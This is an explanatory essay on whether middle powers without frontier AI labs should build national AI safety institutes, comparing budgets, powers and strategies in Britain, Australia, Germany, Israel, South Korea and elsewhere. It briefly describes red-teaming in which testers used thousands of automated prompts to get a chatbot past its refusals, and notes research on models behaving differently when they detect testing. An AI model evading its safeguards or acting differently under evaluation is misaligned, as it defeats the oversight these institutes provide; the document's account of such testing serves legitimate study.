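# Should middle powers without frontier AI labs build national AI safety institutes?

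## What a national AI safety institute does, and which countries have one

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen other governments have since founded one or promised to. Most of those countries have no company that builds advanced models, so their institutes test models built abroad.

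The institutes' official names vary (safety, security, standards), partly because politicians' priorities changed, but their job is much the same. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Frontier labs, the companies that develop such models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments signed a declaration that described frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, a Digital Watch survey from around the end of 2024, reprints the wording in full. A model that fit that description in 2023 is well behind now, and tests written for it become outdated just as fast.

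"Middle power" is a looser term. Chatham House, a London think tank, uses it for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops and who governs it. In practice, that means any other state with real economic or diplomatic weight, including both Germany and Singapore.

### One evaluation, from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In the spring of 2026, The New York Times watched part of one at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where four specialists tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax.

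An institute needs access to a model before it can test it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so testing one requires no permission. A model that a company sells to the public is nearly as easy to reach, since an institute can use it on the same terms as any customer. Access is hardest to get when a model isn't yet on sale, because the developer decides whether to grant pre-release access. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 for fear of what it could do to computer networks, and UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that the company let test it.

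An institute then chooses which risks to study. UK AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. A smaller team has to be more selective. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice on this published by France's institute, INESIA, for evaluators short of time and computing power. INESIA advises them to settle first what decision the result will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. It then recommends running a light evaluation and going deeper only if a signal turns up.

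The anthrax exercise tested whether a chatbot with its safeguards switched on would give instructions it should withhold. A test like this needs a set of requests that the model should refuse and an expert way of recognising a dangerous answer. A capability test instead measures how far the model gets when it attempts a task. For cyber risk, UK AISI used a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

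Writing the questions can be most of the work of testing a model. The US institute partnered with Scale AI, a private company, to produce a chemistry test called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that specialists assembled 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm, and that reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models through the test. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. The models mostly answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn from widely circulated tests and then score higher than they should.

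The team then runs the test. In London the specialists first asked the chatbot for a list of ingredients in several different ways, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and eventually the chatbot produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. A test that stops at the first refusal measures very little, so evaluators try different prompts, settings and tools until the model performs about as well as it can, which they call elicitation. Differences in elicitation can lead two competent teams to get different scores from the same model, which is why the guidance that several institutes agreed in 2026 asks evaluators to record their settings and scoring rules and keep proper logs.

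A model's test score alone can mislead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that has estimated the cost of this kind of work, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, guessed by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. The problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent testing, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A check of the final booking may find nothing wrong even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way.

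Finally, the institute reports its findings, telling the developer first, or at least telling it the most. UK AISI's team broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The institute normally shares such findings with the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. It also reports to government, working with Britain's national security agencies and keeping much of its research between them and the companies. It makes some findings public, sometimes quickly. The Mythos findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. Canada's institute has argued for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous material, such as chemical or cyber datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards.

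Kore and Dhawan note in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that UK AISI's evaluations do not designate any system as safe. This is sensible, because testers can prove that a gap exists by attacking a system successfully, but a failed attack may only mean that they ran out of time. UK AISI told The New York Times that it had found major gaps in every leading model it tested.

### Four functions, and very little power

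AI safety institutes usually test advanced models, conduct research, contribute to standards and exchange information. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all worked on research, standards and international cooperation, with evaluations of advanced models at the centre.

Institutes also do research on problems that no single test can settle. The UK's AI Security Institute studies whether models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which would undermine its other test results. It has published a study on chatbots' ability to shift political opinions. It also funds outside research, and puts its grant funding at over £15 million.

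Institutes also develop testing standards, which may be used more widely than their other work. They write down how to run a test so that results from Singapore and Ottawa can be compared. Singapore's institute, for instance, has set out how to test a whole AI system as people use it, including the software around the model. The US Department of Commerce directs its centre to develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. Critics quoted by Digital Watch see a risk of duplicating the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, which already write standards.

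An institute briefs its country's ministers on expected developments in AI, gives companies a single point of contact in government, and shares findings with its counterparts abroad. In November 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes exists partly to support such exchanges. Governments launched it in May 2024 and have since renamed it, and its members first met in November 2024.

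A country can study open-weight models, write testing guidance and brief its own ministers without anyone's permission, but it can test an unreleased model only if the frontier lab that built it agrees.

A national institute usually cannot stop a release either. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and the companies do not tell its researchers how they trained their top models. If a developer ignored its findings, the institute could inform ministers or publish them, but the release would go ahead unless another authority had the power to intervene. The American arrangement is voluntary too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks participating developers to hand over certain models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. A classified threshold of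 cyber capability determines which models are covered. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The European Union is the exception. Its AI Office contains a safety unit that does the work of an institute, but the office also enforces a binding law, the AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, distinguishes the office from the national bodies on this basis. The office can investigate possible breaches, evaluate a model's capabilities as part of an investigation, and ask a provider to take corrective action. These powers come from the Act, so a country that founds an institute without passing a similar law does not get them.

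### Who has one

The table shows the situation in late 2026. Many of the sums for countries other than Britain and the United States come from Digital Watch's survey, so they are about two years old. A dash means there is no confirmed figure or answer.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Founded | Budget and staff | Power over developers | In the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | November 2023 | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year planned; a further £120m announced in October 2026; about 100 staff | None | Yes |
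| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed CAISSI | November 2023 | $10m appropriation, about $15m with a loan, in fiscal 2026 | None | Yes |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Budget —; many members work part-time and keep jobs in industry | None | Yes |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, built on the existing Digital Trust Centre | Presented May 2024 | $50m grant, starting October 2022 | None | Yes |
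| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Presented May 2024 | — | None | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50m | None | Yes |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Plans announced by end of 2024 | — | — | Yes |
| European Union | AI Office, through its safety unit | January 2024 | €46.5m to set up the whole office | Enforces the AI Act | Yes |
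| Australia | AI Safety Institute | 2026 | — | — | Yes |
| Kenya | Plans announced by end of 2024 | — | — | — | Yes |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | By mid-2026 | — | — | No |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | By mid-2026 | — | — | No |
| Germany | Institute in preparation in 2025 | — | — | — | No |

The figures in the budget column are not directly comparable. Britain's £60m is annual funding, while Canada's C$50m is a total. Singapore's grant predates its institute, and the European figure funded an office with several other jobs. Network membership doesn't indicate capacity either. Kenya is a member on the basis of an announced plan, while India and China have formed institutes but are not members.

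Some countries with sizeable AI industries have no confirmed institute. In 2025, Kore and Dhawan listed Israel and Brazil among the countries with an institute on the way, and Brazil had announced at that year's Paris summit that its institute would focus on environmental uses, but neither country has a confirmed working institute. The United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and Taiwan have no confirmed institute either, and none of the five belongs to the network. A ministry or security agency in any of these countries could still be testing AI models under another name.

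In the United States, CAISI succeeded the AI Safety Institute in 2025 and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Canada's institute is also abbreviated CAISI. Published figures for the US centre's budget include $10m, $11m and $15m. Congress appropriated up to $10m for fiscal 2026, and the Institute for Progress reaches $15m by adding one year's share of a two-year, $10m loan. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from the centre's parent agency, lists a baseline of $11.0m and a request for $28.0m for fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress estimates that even a limited version of the centre would need $26m a year, and one equipped for all its assigned tasks would need $84m.

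The United States has the most frontier labs but one of the weaker institutes, at least on paper. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The month before, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House. A small country with a stable budget could plausibly be a steadier partner, even with less access.

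### What Britain spends

UK AISI is the institute that other governments most often cite as a model, so its cost matters, but published totals differ. Digital Watch reports £100m "through 2030". Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports £240m received in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66m. The New York Times reports £360m.

A table published in October 2025 by the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the institute £66m for the financial year 2025/26 and £60m for each of the four years to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The £240m that ministers announced in the Spending Review of June 2025 is the total for those four years, which began in April 2026. DSIT labels the money as planned activity "to maintain current operations", so the plan included no expansion. This plan has replaced the founding commitment of £100m made in 2023.

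The newspaper's £360m total probably includes spending from before April 2025, since DSIT's figures for all five years add up to £306m, but the newspaper gives no breakdown. The total was in print by May, months before the government promised an extra £120m on 24 October 2026, so it can't be the sum of that promise and the £240m. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the extra £120m, and *Budget Bytes* (2026), a guide to the Budget by the trade association techUK, also lists it.

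£60m a year is the figure to use for comparison with other countries. That is about $80m at the exchange rate The New York Times used, which is consistent with the Associated Press' statement that the American centre gets roughly an eighth as much. AFP does not say what period the October funding covers, but if it covered the same four years, the budget would rise to £90m a year.

Staff costs appear to take up less than half of UK AISI's budget, leaving the rest for computing, contractors, grants and other expenses. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000. A hundred people on that salary would cost £14.5m, or about £26m with the 1.8 multiplier that the Institute for Progress uses for the full cost of an American government employee. These rough numbers suggest that a country could match the British headcount for much less than the British budget, if it could find the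 people.

### Why Britain is a borderline case

Britain fits the definition of a middle power, and Chatham House treats it as one. It is less clearly a country without a frontier lab, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But DeepMind belongs to an American company, and the other models that UK AISI most needs to examine come from OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. The institute therefore depends on American firms' consent to test unreleased models, as a Canadian or Australian institute would.

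UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Kore and Dhawan credit Sunak with securing the companies' commitments to provide models before release. Few heads of government could expect such a meeting, and few have since offered a testing body anything close to £60m a year. UK AISI's record is therefore good evidence of what an institute can do without a domestic frontier lab, but weaker evidence of what the next country to found an institute will get.

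## The case that countries without an institute pay a technical and geopolitical price

Britain's experience shows that a country can test frontier models without building any. Some people go further and argue that a country that could have an institute but doesn't is already worse off without one. *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) makes an unusually full case for this view. It appeared in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence and security think tank, when Australia had promised to found an institute but had not yet done so.

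The position comes down to seven claims. On the technical side, a government without an institute:

1. cannot judge what developers say about their own models;
2. cannot check how those models behave in its own languages and public systems;
3. cannot respond competently when an AI system causes an incident.

On the geopolitical side, it:

4. has no seat where governments agree on test methods;
5. depends on what other governments choose to tell it;
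6. can find that dependence turned against it in negotiations;
7. breaks a promise it made to its allies.

The Australian article makes the geopolitical claims almost explicitly. The technical claims are implicit in its point that Australia should rely less on others for "technical AI safety and security", and they need to be stated explicitly before anyone can test them.

### What the technical claims depend on

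Developers often publish their own test results when they release a model. A health ministry that wants to buy the model has to decide how far to trust those results, and it has reason for doubt, since UK AISI found major gaps in every leading model it tested. But a government without an institute only loses out if its own testers would have learned something it couldn't have read for free. An official in Canberra could read UK AISI's public findings on Mythos as easily as one in London. The claim that countries without an institute lose out is stronger for the findings that UK AISI doesn't publish.

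A more modest version of the argument is that an official who has never run an evaluation may not know to ask how hard the testers tried to get a model to comply before they recorded a refusal, and so may mistake a weak test for a strong one. A few people with hands-on experience could fix that, though they wouldn't have to work in a national institute.

Other governments are least likely to test models in a country's own languages and public systems. Britain has no particular reason to test a model in Hebrew or inside a German tax office. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a national problem that computers handle Hebrew and Arabic less well than English, and the programme includes work to narrow the gap. The argument holds, though, only if models also fail in these languages in ways that matter and that an English test would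 miss.

Gaps in a model's non-English safeguards matter more for some risks than for others. Someone who wants help with a weapon can ask in English, so a gap in the Hebrew safeguards adds little danger. But a patient who asks for medical advice in Arabic depends on the quality of the model's Arabic answer. The argument therefore concerns everyday failures at least as much as catastrophic ones, and the part about language is weaker for English-speaking Australia than for Germany or Israel.

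An institute could also help a country respond to AI incidents. Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's computers and starts moving files. The hospital's staff can disconnect machines, and a national cyber agency can trace the intrusion, but they may not know which model was behind it, whether the model would do the same elsewhere, or what to demand from its developer. Institute staff who had spent months testing similar models would have a head start on these questions. This would help only if the cyber agency didn't already have such people and the institute could spare them during the incident. Someone would also have to report the incident, and an institute can't force a foreign developer to do that.

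### What the geopolitical claims depend on

Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, supported the call for an institute. He said that Australia risked having "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future", and that an institute would let it help guide the technology.

Turning a testing team into a say over AI systems takes more steps than this suggests. Testers from several countries would have to agree on methods, and those methods would have to be adopted in contracts, standards or laws that developers care about. Australia's delegates would have to change the text, which is harder than attending the meeting. Membership would also have to depend on having an institute, which it doesn't strictly do, since Kenya belongs to the network based on an announced plan.

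In April 2025, the argument about dependence relied heavily on US policy. The Strategist described an American government that was deregulating its technology sector and racing China to build artificial general intelligence, a theoretical system that would rival human thinking. It argued that this would make frontier labs less likely to deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, so countries like Australia had to act for themselves.

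The American government now asks to see some models before release. In June 2026, Anthropic temporarily restricted access to its most powerful models to comply with a US Department of Commerce order, according to Wrobel's Times of Israel article, *Israel must build own AI infrastructure or risk dependence on foreign tech*. For allies, this kind of intervention is arguably a bigger worry than a government that leaves the industry alone, because it lets the US government decide which models they get.

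The June restriction also points to a weakness in the claim about negotiations. The Australian article warns that other countries have used dependency as a bargaining chip in other areas of security, but it gives no example. A foreign government could withhold either the models or knowledge about them, and an institute would help only with a lack of knowledge. It could tell ministers how dangerous a model is, and perhaps which open-weight model would do as a stopgap, but a testing team in Canberra or Jerusalem could not have restored access to Anthropic's models in June.

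So an institute strengthens a country's bargaining position only when the other side uses test results and warnings as leverage. For instance, a government might share what it knows about a dangerous model only with countries that support it on trade. This danger is narrower than the word "dependency" suggests.

The promise to allies dates from the Seoul summit of May 2024. According to the Australian article, Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration that had yet to meet its commitments. This is doubtful, because the encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists Germany and Italy alongside Australia among the parties that agreed at Seoul to form a network of institutes, and Germany's government did not decide to set up an institute until 2026. The article may have counted the European Union's AI Office as meeting both countries' commitments.

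Breaking a promise harms a country only if the promise was definite and the other parties mind. The article names Britain, South Korea and the European Union as the partners Australia was letting down. If any of them penalised Australia for the delay, the penalty had no obvious lasting effect, since Britain signed an agreement with the Australian institute while it was still new.

### Australia chose an institute that would not provoke Washington

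In early 2025, Australia was considering a law as well as an institute. Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, had consulted on "mandatory guardrails". One option was an Australian AI Act, in line with the European one, that would impose basic requirements on high-risk models. In March, Australian AI experts published an open letter asking for both the law and the institute, and kept it open for signatures until the election.

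Australia's plans to regulate high-risk AI faced opposition from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X. The association complained about the plans in a submission that also urged President Trump to bring Australia's News Media Bargaining Code into the trade dispute between the two countries. The Strategist treated this as a reason to press ahead with an institute, which Australia could create immediately and without the same political risk.

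An institute is a shrewd political choice because it can't make a company do anything, so it is fairly safe from trade retaliation. But if the complaint is that Australia has little say over the AI systems it uses, a body with no power over their developers is only a partial answer. The experts who signed the letter seem to have recognized this, since they asked for more than an institute.

The article also said that transformative AI was a realistic prospect within the next term of government, and that Australians worried more about AI risks than people in any other country with available data. These are reasons for a government to act soon, but they don't favour an institute over, say, a larger AI team in the national cyber agency.

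The Australian government did found an institute. AI Data & Analytics Network's *Australia forms new institute to strengthen AI safety* describes its job as monitoring and evaluating new AI technologies, sharing information about their risks and harms, and identifying future risks early enough for the government to prepare safeguards. This is close to what the advocates had asked for, though it addresses their technical arguments better than their geopolitical ones.

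On 25 May 2026, British and Australian ministers met in Canberra and signed a memorandum of understanding between the two countries' institutes. Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* sets out what they agreed to do:

- track what frontier models can do, including how attackers and defenders could use them in cyberspace;
- share insights and research findings;
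- develop common practice for testing AI systems;
- make staff exchanges possible.

Tim Ayres, Australia's minister for industry and innovation, said that the agreement would help the institutes "share expertise" and identify risks early.

Australia cooperated with Britain on some AI issues before it had an institute. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* notes that the two countries signed a memorandum on online safety and security in 2024, which covered the harms of generative AI and committed them to shared research projects. But that agreement dealt mostly with matters such as illegal content and child safety. To discuss how to test a frontier model, Britain needed people on the other side who do the same work.

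The staff exchanges may be the most useful part. A few months inside UK AISI would probably teach an Australian tester more than any guidance document. But the British announcement doesn't mention access to unreleased models. Australia still depends largely on other people's findings, as its advocates feared, though it now does so on better terms and with the prospect of having something to offer in return.

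### Germany wants an institute that can match the labs

In 2026 Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to set up an AI security institute. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the institute will analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models, work with similar bodies abroad and develop shared standards with international partners. Its stated goal is to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany.

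The Australian article began with a promise to allies, while the immediate background in Germany was UK AISI's testing of Anthropic's Mythos series and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had drawn international attention to what such an institute could find out. Germany and the rest of the European Union also relied on American and Chinese companies for frontier models, and The Decoder stresses those companies' close ties to their home governments. Anthropic, for example, reportedly sends engineers to help the American government deploy Anthropic's models, including for offensive operations.

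Germany could have relied on the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers that no national institute can match. But when Germany made its decision, there was no official confirmation that Anthropic or OpenAI had agreed to help the EU test frontier models for cybersecurity risks. Bloomberg had reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get access to Mythos, but the agency couldn't comment when The Decoder asked. UK AISI, which has no legal powers, had already tested the model. German officials could reasonably conclude that skill and good relations with the labs mattered more than legal authority.

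Bitkom, the German IT industry's association, wants the new institute to follow the British model "as closely as possible". It asks for salaries outside the standard public pay scales to attract technical people with an international reputation. It also wants agile structures, secure infrastructure and political backing at the highest level. These measures are meant to let German testers deal with Anthropic or OpenAI as equals.

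Most of these demands match something that helped UK AISI or plausibly did. UK AISI can offer its specialists six-figure salaries. A lab has good reason not to share an unreleased model with a government whose computers might leak it. UK AISI's access to models began with a prime minister's personal effort. Political backing may be the hardest of the four to write into a founding plan, because it lasts only as long as a particular chancellor stays interested.

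Bitkom's list also complicates the case for founding an institute. If an institute needs everything on it to be useful, a country can found one, staff it on ordinary civil-service terms, and still be unable to judge what the labs tell it. That country would still have the disadvantages of lacking an institute, and would also be paying for one.

The German institute has no confirmed head, budget or opening date, so its progress since the decision is hard to judge. It may be hiring quietly, because a body that answers to security officials has less reason to advertise.

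About two years passed between the Seoul summit and the council's decision, and no one in the public debate has identified any harm to Germany from the delay. Nobody in The Decoder's account points to a model that German officials misjudged or an attack that they mishandled because they lacked testers. The Australian article has no such case either. The argument could still be right, because governments often pay for protection before anything goes wrong. But it rests on a forecast, so someone who doubts the forecast can reject the conclusion without disputing any facts about the past.

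### Israel has a strong AI industry and no established institute

Israel is the hardest of the three countries to reconcile with this position, because it has done well in AI without an institute. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), a draft strategy that the government's technology agency released for comment in April, puts high-tech at roughly 17% of the economy and more than half of exports. It ranks Israel among the world's top five countries for founding AI companies and for investment in them, and first relative to population. But the strategy concentrates on applications, the hardware and software that AI needs, and AI that acts in the physical world. It doesn't aim to lead in large models, where the Authority expects the United States to stay ahead.

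The draft nonetheless accepts much of the geopolitical argument. The Authority says access to advanced AI resources increasingly depends on alliances. Its main example is Pax Silica, an American-led agreement of December 2025 to secure supply chains, from critical minerals and energy to chips and AI infrastructure. Israel was one of the seven founding signatories. The Authority expects the countries that take up positions early to have the most influence over the terms, much like the Australian point about a seat at the table.

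Israel draws a different conclusion from it. The Authority wants to earn the country's place with cybersecurity, chips and research that its partners would miss. Its five-year targets include top-tier status under the framework of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls American technology exports, and technological partnerships with at least three other Pax Silica countries. Israel joined Pax Silica without an established safety institute, so an institute was evidently not required for membership.

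Pax Silica is about supply chains, though, and a country could have a strong position in it without having any say in how AI models are tested. The Authority wants a say, and its targets also include active participation in developing AI governance standards. A year earlier, it had described Israel as an influential participant in international forums including the OECD, the UN and "the AI Safety Institutes". It is unclear what Israel's participation in the institutes involved, as it doesn't belong to their network.

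Israel seemed to be preparing an institute in 2025, but there is no confirmed current plan for one. Several other bodies have similar names or related jobs, including a knowledge and coordination centre that the innovation ministry founded in early 2024. The Israel Innovation Authority lists seven responsibilities for the centre, among them helping regulators, advising the government and leading Israel's part in international work on standards. Testing models isn't on the list, and the Authority wrote that the centre needed more staff with relevant expertise.

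In November 2026 the government also announced the launch of a National Institute for Impact-Oriented Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to apply AI in public services. JNS's *Israel's national infrastructure will run on AI within a few years* (2026) lists teaching mathematics to nine- and ten-year-olds and congestion on a major motorway among the challenges the institute could address.

Israel's closest thing to a safety institute is a group of planned AI-security laboratories, which the government announced in August in the National AI Directorate's *Israel Launches National AI Action Plan* (2026). The directorate will develop them with the National Cyber Directorate to defend AI systems. That work overlaps with testing, because defenders look for weaknesses by attacking a system themselves. Israel's armed forces and intelligence services may be doing more without disclosing it. The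 2025 programme expressly leaves defence to other bodies.

No prominent figure in Israel seems to be publicly advocating a safety institute, although officials may have argued for one in private. The public debate is about funding and computing power. In August 2025 a government committee under Yaakov Nagel proposed spending 25 billion shekels on AI, including about 18 billion on a state-owned supercomputer. Sobelman and Genkin (2025), in *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, criticised the committee for pursuing status symbols. They would rather spread the computing among universities, a modest government centre and private companies, and they do not propose a body to test models. The government's later plan was much smaller, and Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* criticised it mainly for lacking an itemised budget and leaving the most important questions unanswered.

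Sobelman and Genkin concluded that Israel rose in two international rankings of AI readiness only because the compilers mistook a paper by two ministries for a formally adopted national policy. This complicates the argument about a seat at the table, because a government could found an institute just to be listed as having one, and other governments might well count it.

The technical claims are the better place to look for evidence that lacking an institute has hurt Israel. Erez Askal, who heads the National AI Directorate in the prime minister's office, expects energy, water and hospitals to run on AI within five to seven years. "If it's not your AI, you have no control over your country," he told a conference in Tel Aviv in November 2026. Wrobel reports that Askal proposes building a national model and the energy supply, computing power and workforce to go with it, at an estimated $2 billion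 to $5 billion a year. The government has committed none of this money so far.

An institute with UK AISI's planned budget would cost about $80 million a year, or at most 4% of that estimate. It would be a poor substitute for what Askal wants, because owning a model gives a country some protection against a foreign supplier cutting it off, which testing models does not. But an Israeli model would need testing too, since it could also give a hospital bad advice. Until one exists, any hospital or water company that adopts AI will probably use foreign models, and someone will have to check how those models behave in Hebrew, under attack, and when connected to real pumps. Askal also wants AI systems to be trustworthy and secure, with clear accountability for what they do. Israel does not appear to have said publicly who will do the checking.

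## The case that an institute should help a country adopt AI

When a hospital relies on a model built abroad, its patients are affected mainly by how well the model works in that hospital. Some people conclude from cases like this that a country that imports its models gains most from adoption, meaning the use of AI by firms, public services and citizens. They want its institute to make adoption easier, which is a different job from the one security-minded advocates have in mind.

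Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern make the economic argument in *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 guest commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. They think Britain and Canada can't keep pace with the United States and China in building ever larger models, and don't need to. Some military systems may need a model that is milliseconds faster than an adversary's. But in manufacturing, healthcare or shipping, a model close to the most advanced is good enough, provided that people use it widely in their daily work.

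The paper argues that people will trust and accept AI only if those who deploy it put safety first, and calls safety "the tracks on which it progresses". It proposes a partnership in which Britain and Canada would buy systems together, recognise each other's certificates and combine the expertise of their institutes. Their joint testing would cover both near-term security threats and "long-term existential risk", so this argument for adoption doesn't require anyone to stop studying frontier models.

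According to the commentary, both countries have struggled to turn their research strengths into working systems because of a lack of scale. An institute can't do much about that. It could help if buyers are holding back because they don't trust the products, but the commentary gives no figures to show that they are.

### Two versions of the argument

The moderate version of the case is that an institute should test products that people already use, write guidance, support domestic firms and reassure buyers. Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The clinic needs to know how often the chatbot gets a dose wrong in the local language and whether it can be tricked into revealing someone's records. An institute could test the product as sold and publish a method that other clinics could reuse.

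*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, comes close to this position. ITIF objected to a South Korean rule that imposes safety duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, because it considers computing power a poor guide to risk. It wanted the country's institute to instead test deployed models in high-impact sectors, monitor their failures and publish the findings.

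When an institute tests models after deployment, people may already have been harmed by the time it finds a fault. That matters more for a model that can break into computer networks than for one that gives clumsy answers about medicines. But few importing countries can test a model before release, so many would give up little by starting with models already on the market.

The stronger version of the argument is that attention to frontier risk harms a country because it frightens investors, invites regulation and wastes scarce experts' time. Its best-known advocate is JD Vance, the US vice president, who complained of "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit in February 2025. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes that speech and traces a wider change of mood among Western governments. Vance was mostly attacking regulation, though, so his argument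 doesn't directly apply to a body that only runs tests.

An institute without regulatory power imposes no compliance costs and can't order a company to delay a release, so investors have less reason to worry about it than about regulation. Kraus recounts how Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a co-founder of the AI company Mistral, warned in 2023 that the EU's AI Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. Britain has the best-funded institute of any middle power and, by RUSI's account, the highest concentration of start-ups and venture capital in Europe. That doesn't prove that the institute has deterred no investors, but any effect on them can't have been very large.

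An institute might still slow a release indirectly. A developer could choose to wait for its results, or a minister could read them and press the company to wait. The 30-day preview that the American government asks for could delay a release even though it is voluntary. A middle power has less leverage than the United States, and a developer that found the institute's tests tiresome could stop sharing unreleased models.

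The claim that institutes invite regulation has some merit. If testers show that a model helps hackers, some voters and legislators will want a law, and several of the people who campaigned for Australia's institute also wanted a law. But an institute can also give a government a reason not to legislate. ITIF hoped that testing by South Korea's institute would replace a legal threshold, and India has an institute but has explicitly decided against a separate AI law. Whether an institute leads to regulation seems to depend mostly on what the government already wanted.

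The point about scarce experts is the most persuasive of the three, particularly for a small country. A specialist who spends a year attacking chatbots can't work on a hospital's software during that time. The loss is smaller if the same person can later tell the hospital which product to avoid, which is roughly the aim of the moderate version.

### South Korea's institute promised companies that it would not regulate them

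South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Its first director, the information security professor Kim Myung-joo, told reporters that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", and that it would make sure Korean AI companies met no obstacles when they expanded abroad (Asia Business Daily, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). He also described it as an organisation that supports local companies by reducing risks that could hold back their "global competitiveness" (The Korea Times, 2024).

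The institute still describes itself in much the same way. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* says that the institute evaluates the risks of AI models and researches ways to prevent them, and that its commitments include helping Korean companies compete and expand globally. Its *AI Safety Policy* page offers companies advice on international evaluations, certification and foreign regulations.

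This helps people who sell AI, which isn't quite the same as helping people who use it. A Korean company that wants to sell software in Germany has to satisfy European rules, and Kim said on opening day that he hoped Korea's planned AI law would be compatible with the EU's. Advice on those rules could help the company win a contract in Munich without giving a hospital in Busan any information about the product. The two kinds of help overlap when a certificate earned for export also reassures buyers at home.

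They can also conflict. On the day the institute opened, 24 organisations from industry, universities and research joined a consortium centred on the institute. Kim said the members would share solutions so that safety regulations did not become obstacles. If the institute later found a serious fault in a member's product, it would have to choose between warning the public and protecting a relationship it needs. An institute with no power to demand information relies on companies' goodwill, so it has a reason to stay quiet or soften what it publishes.

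The Korean institute is not known to have suppressed a result, though outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it if it had. Publishing its findings, as ITIF proposes, would help, especially if the institute committed to doing so before a test began. It could also assign advice and testing to separate teams. Neither measure would remove the conflict entirely, because a company could still refuse to cooperate next time.

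Despite its promises to industry, the institute hasn't followed the stronger version of the adoption argument. In 2024, Kim listed AI systems that copy themselves, AI weapons and superintelligence among current risks, alongside deepfakes and ordinary malfunctions. The institute's policy work includes collecting information on AI risks to national security and assessing how AI could expose weaknesses in national infrastructure. IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) describes the institute's work with an American policy organisation on frontier risks.

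This was a lot of work for a small team. The institute opened with eight people on loan from its parent, the research institute ETRI, and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. With so few staff, helping companies with foreign paperwork takes people away from testing models.

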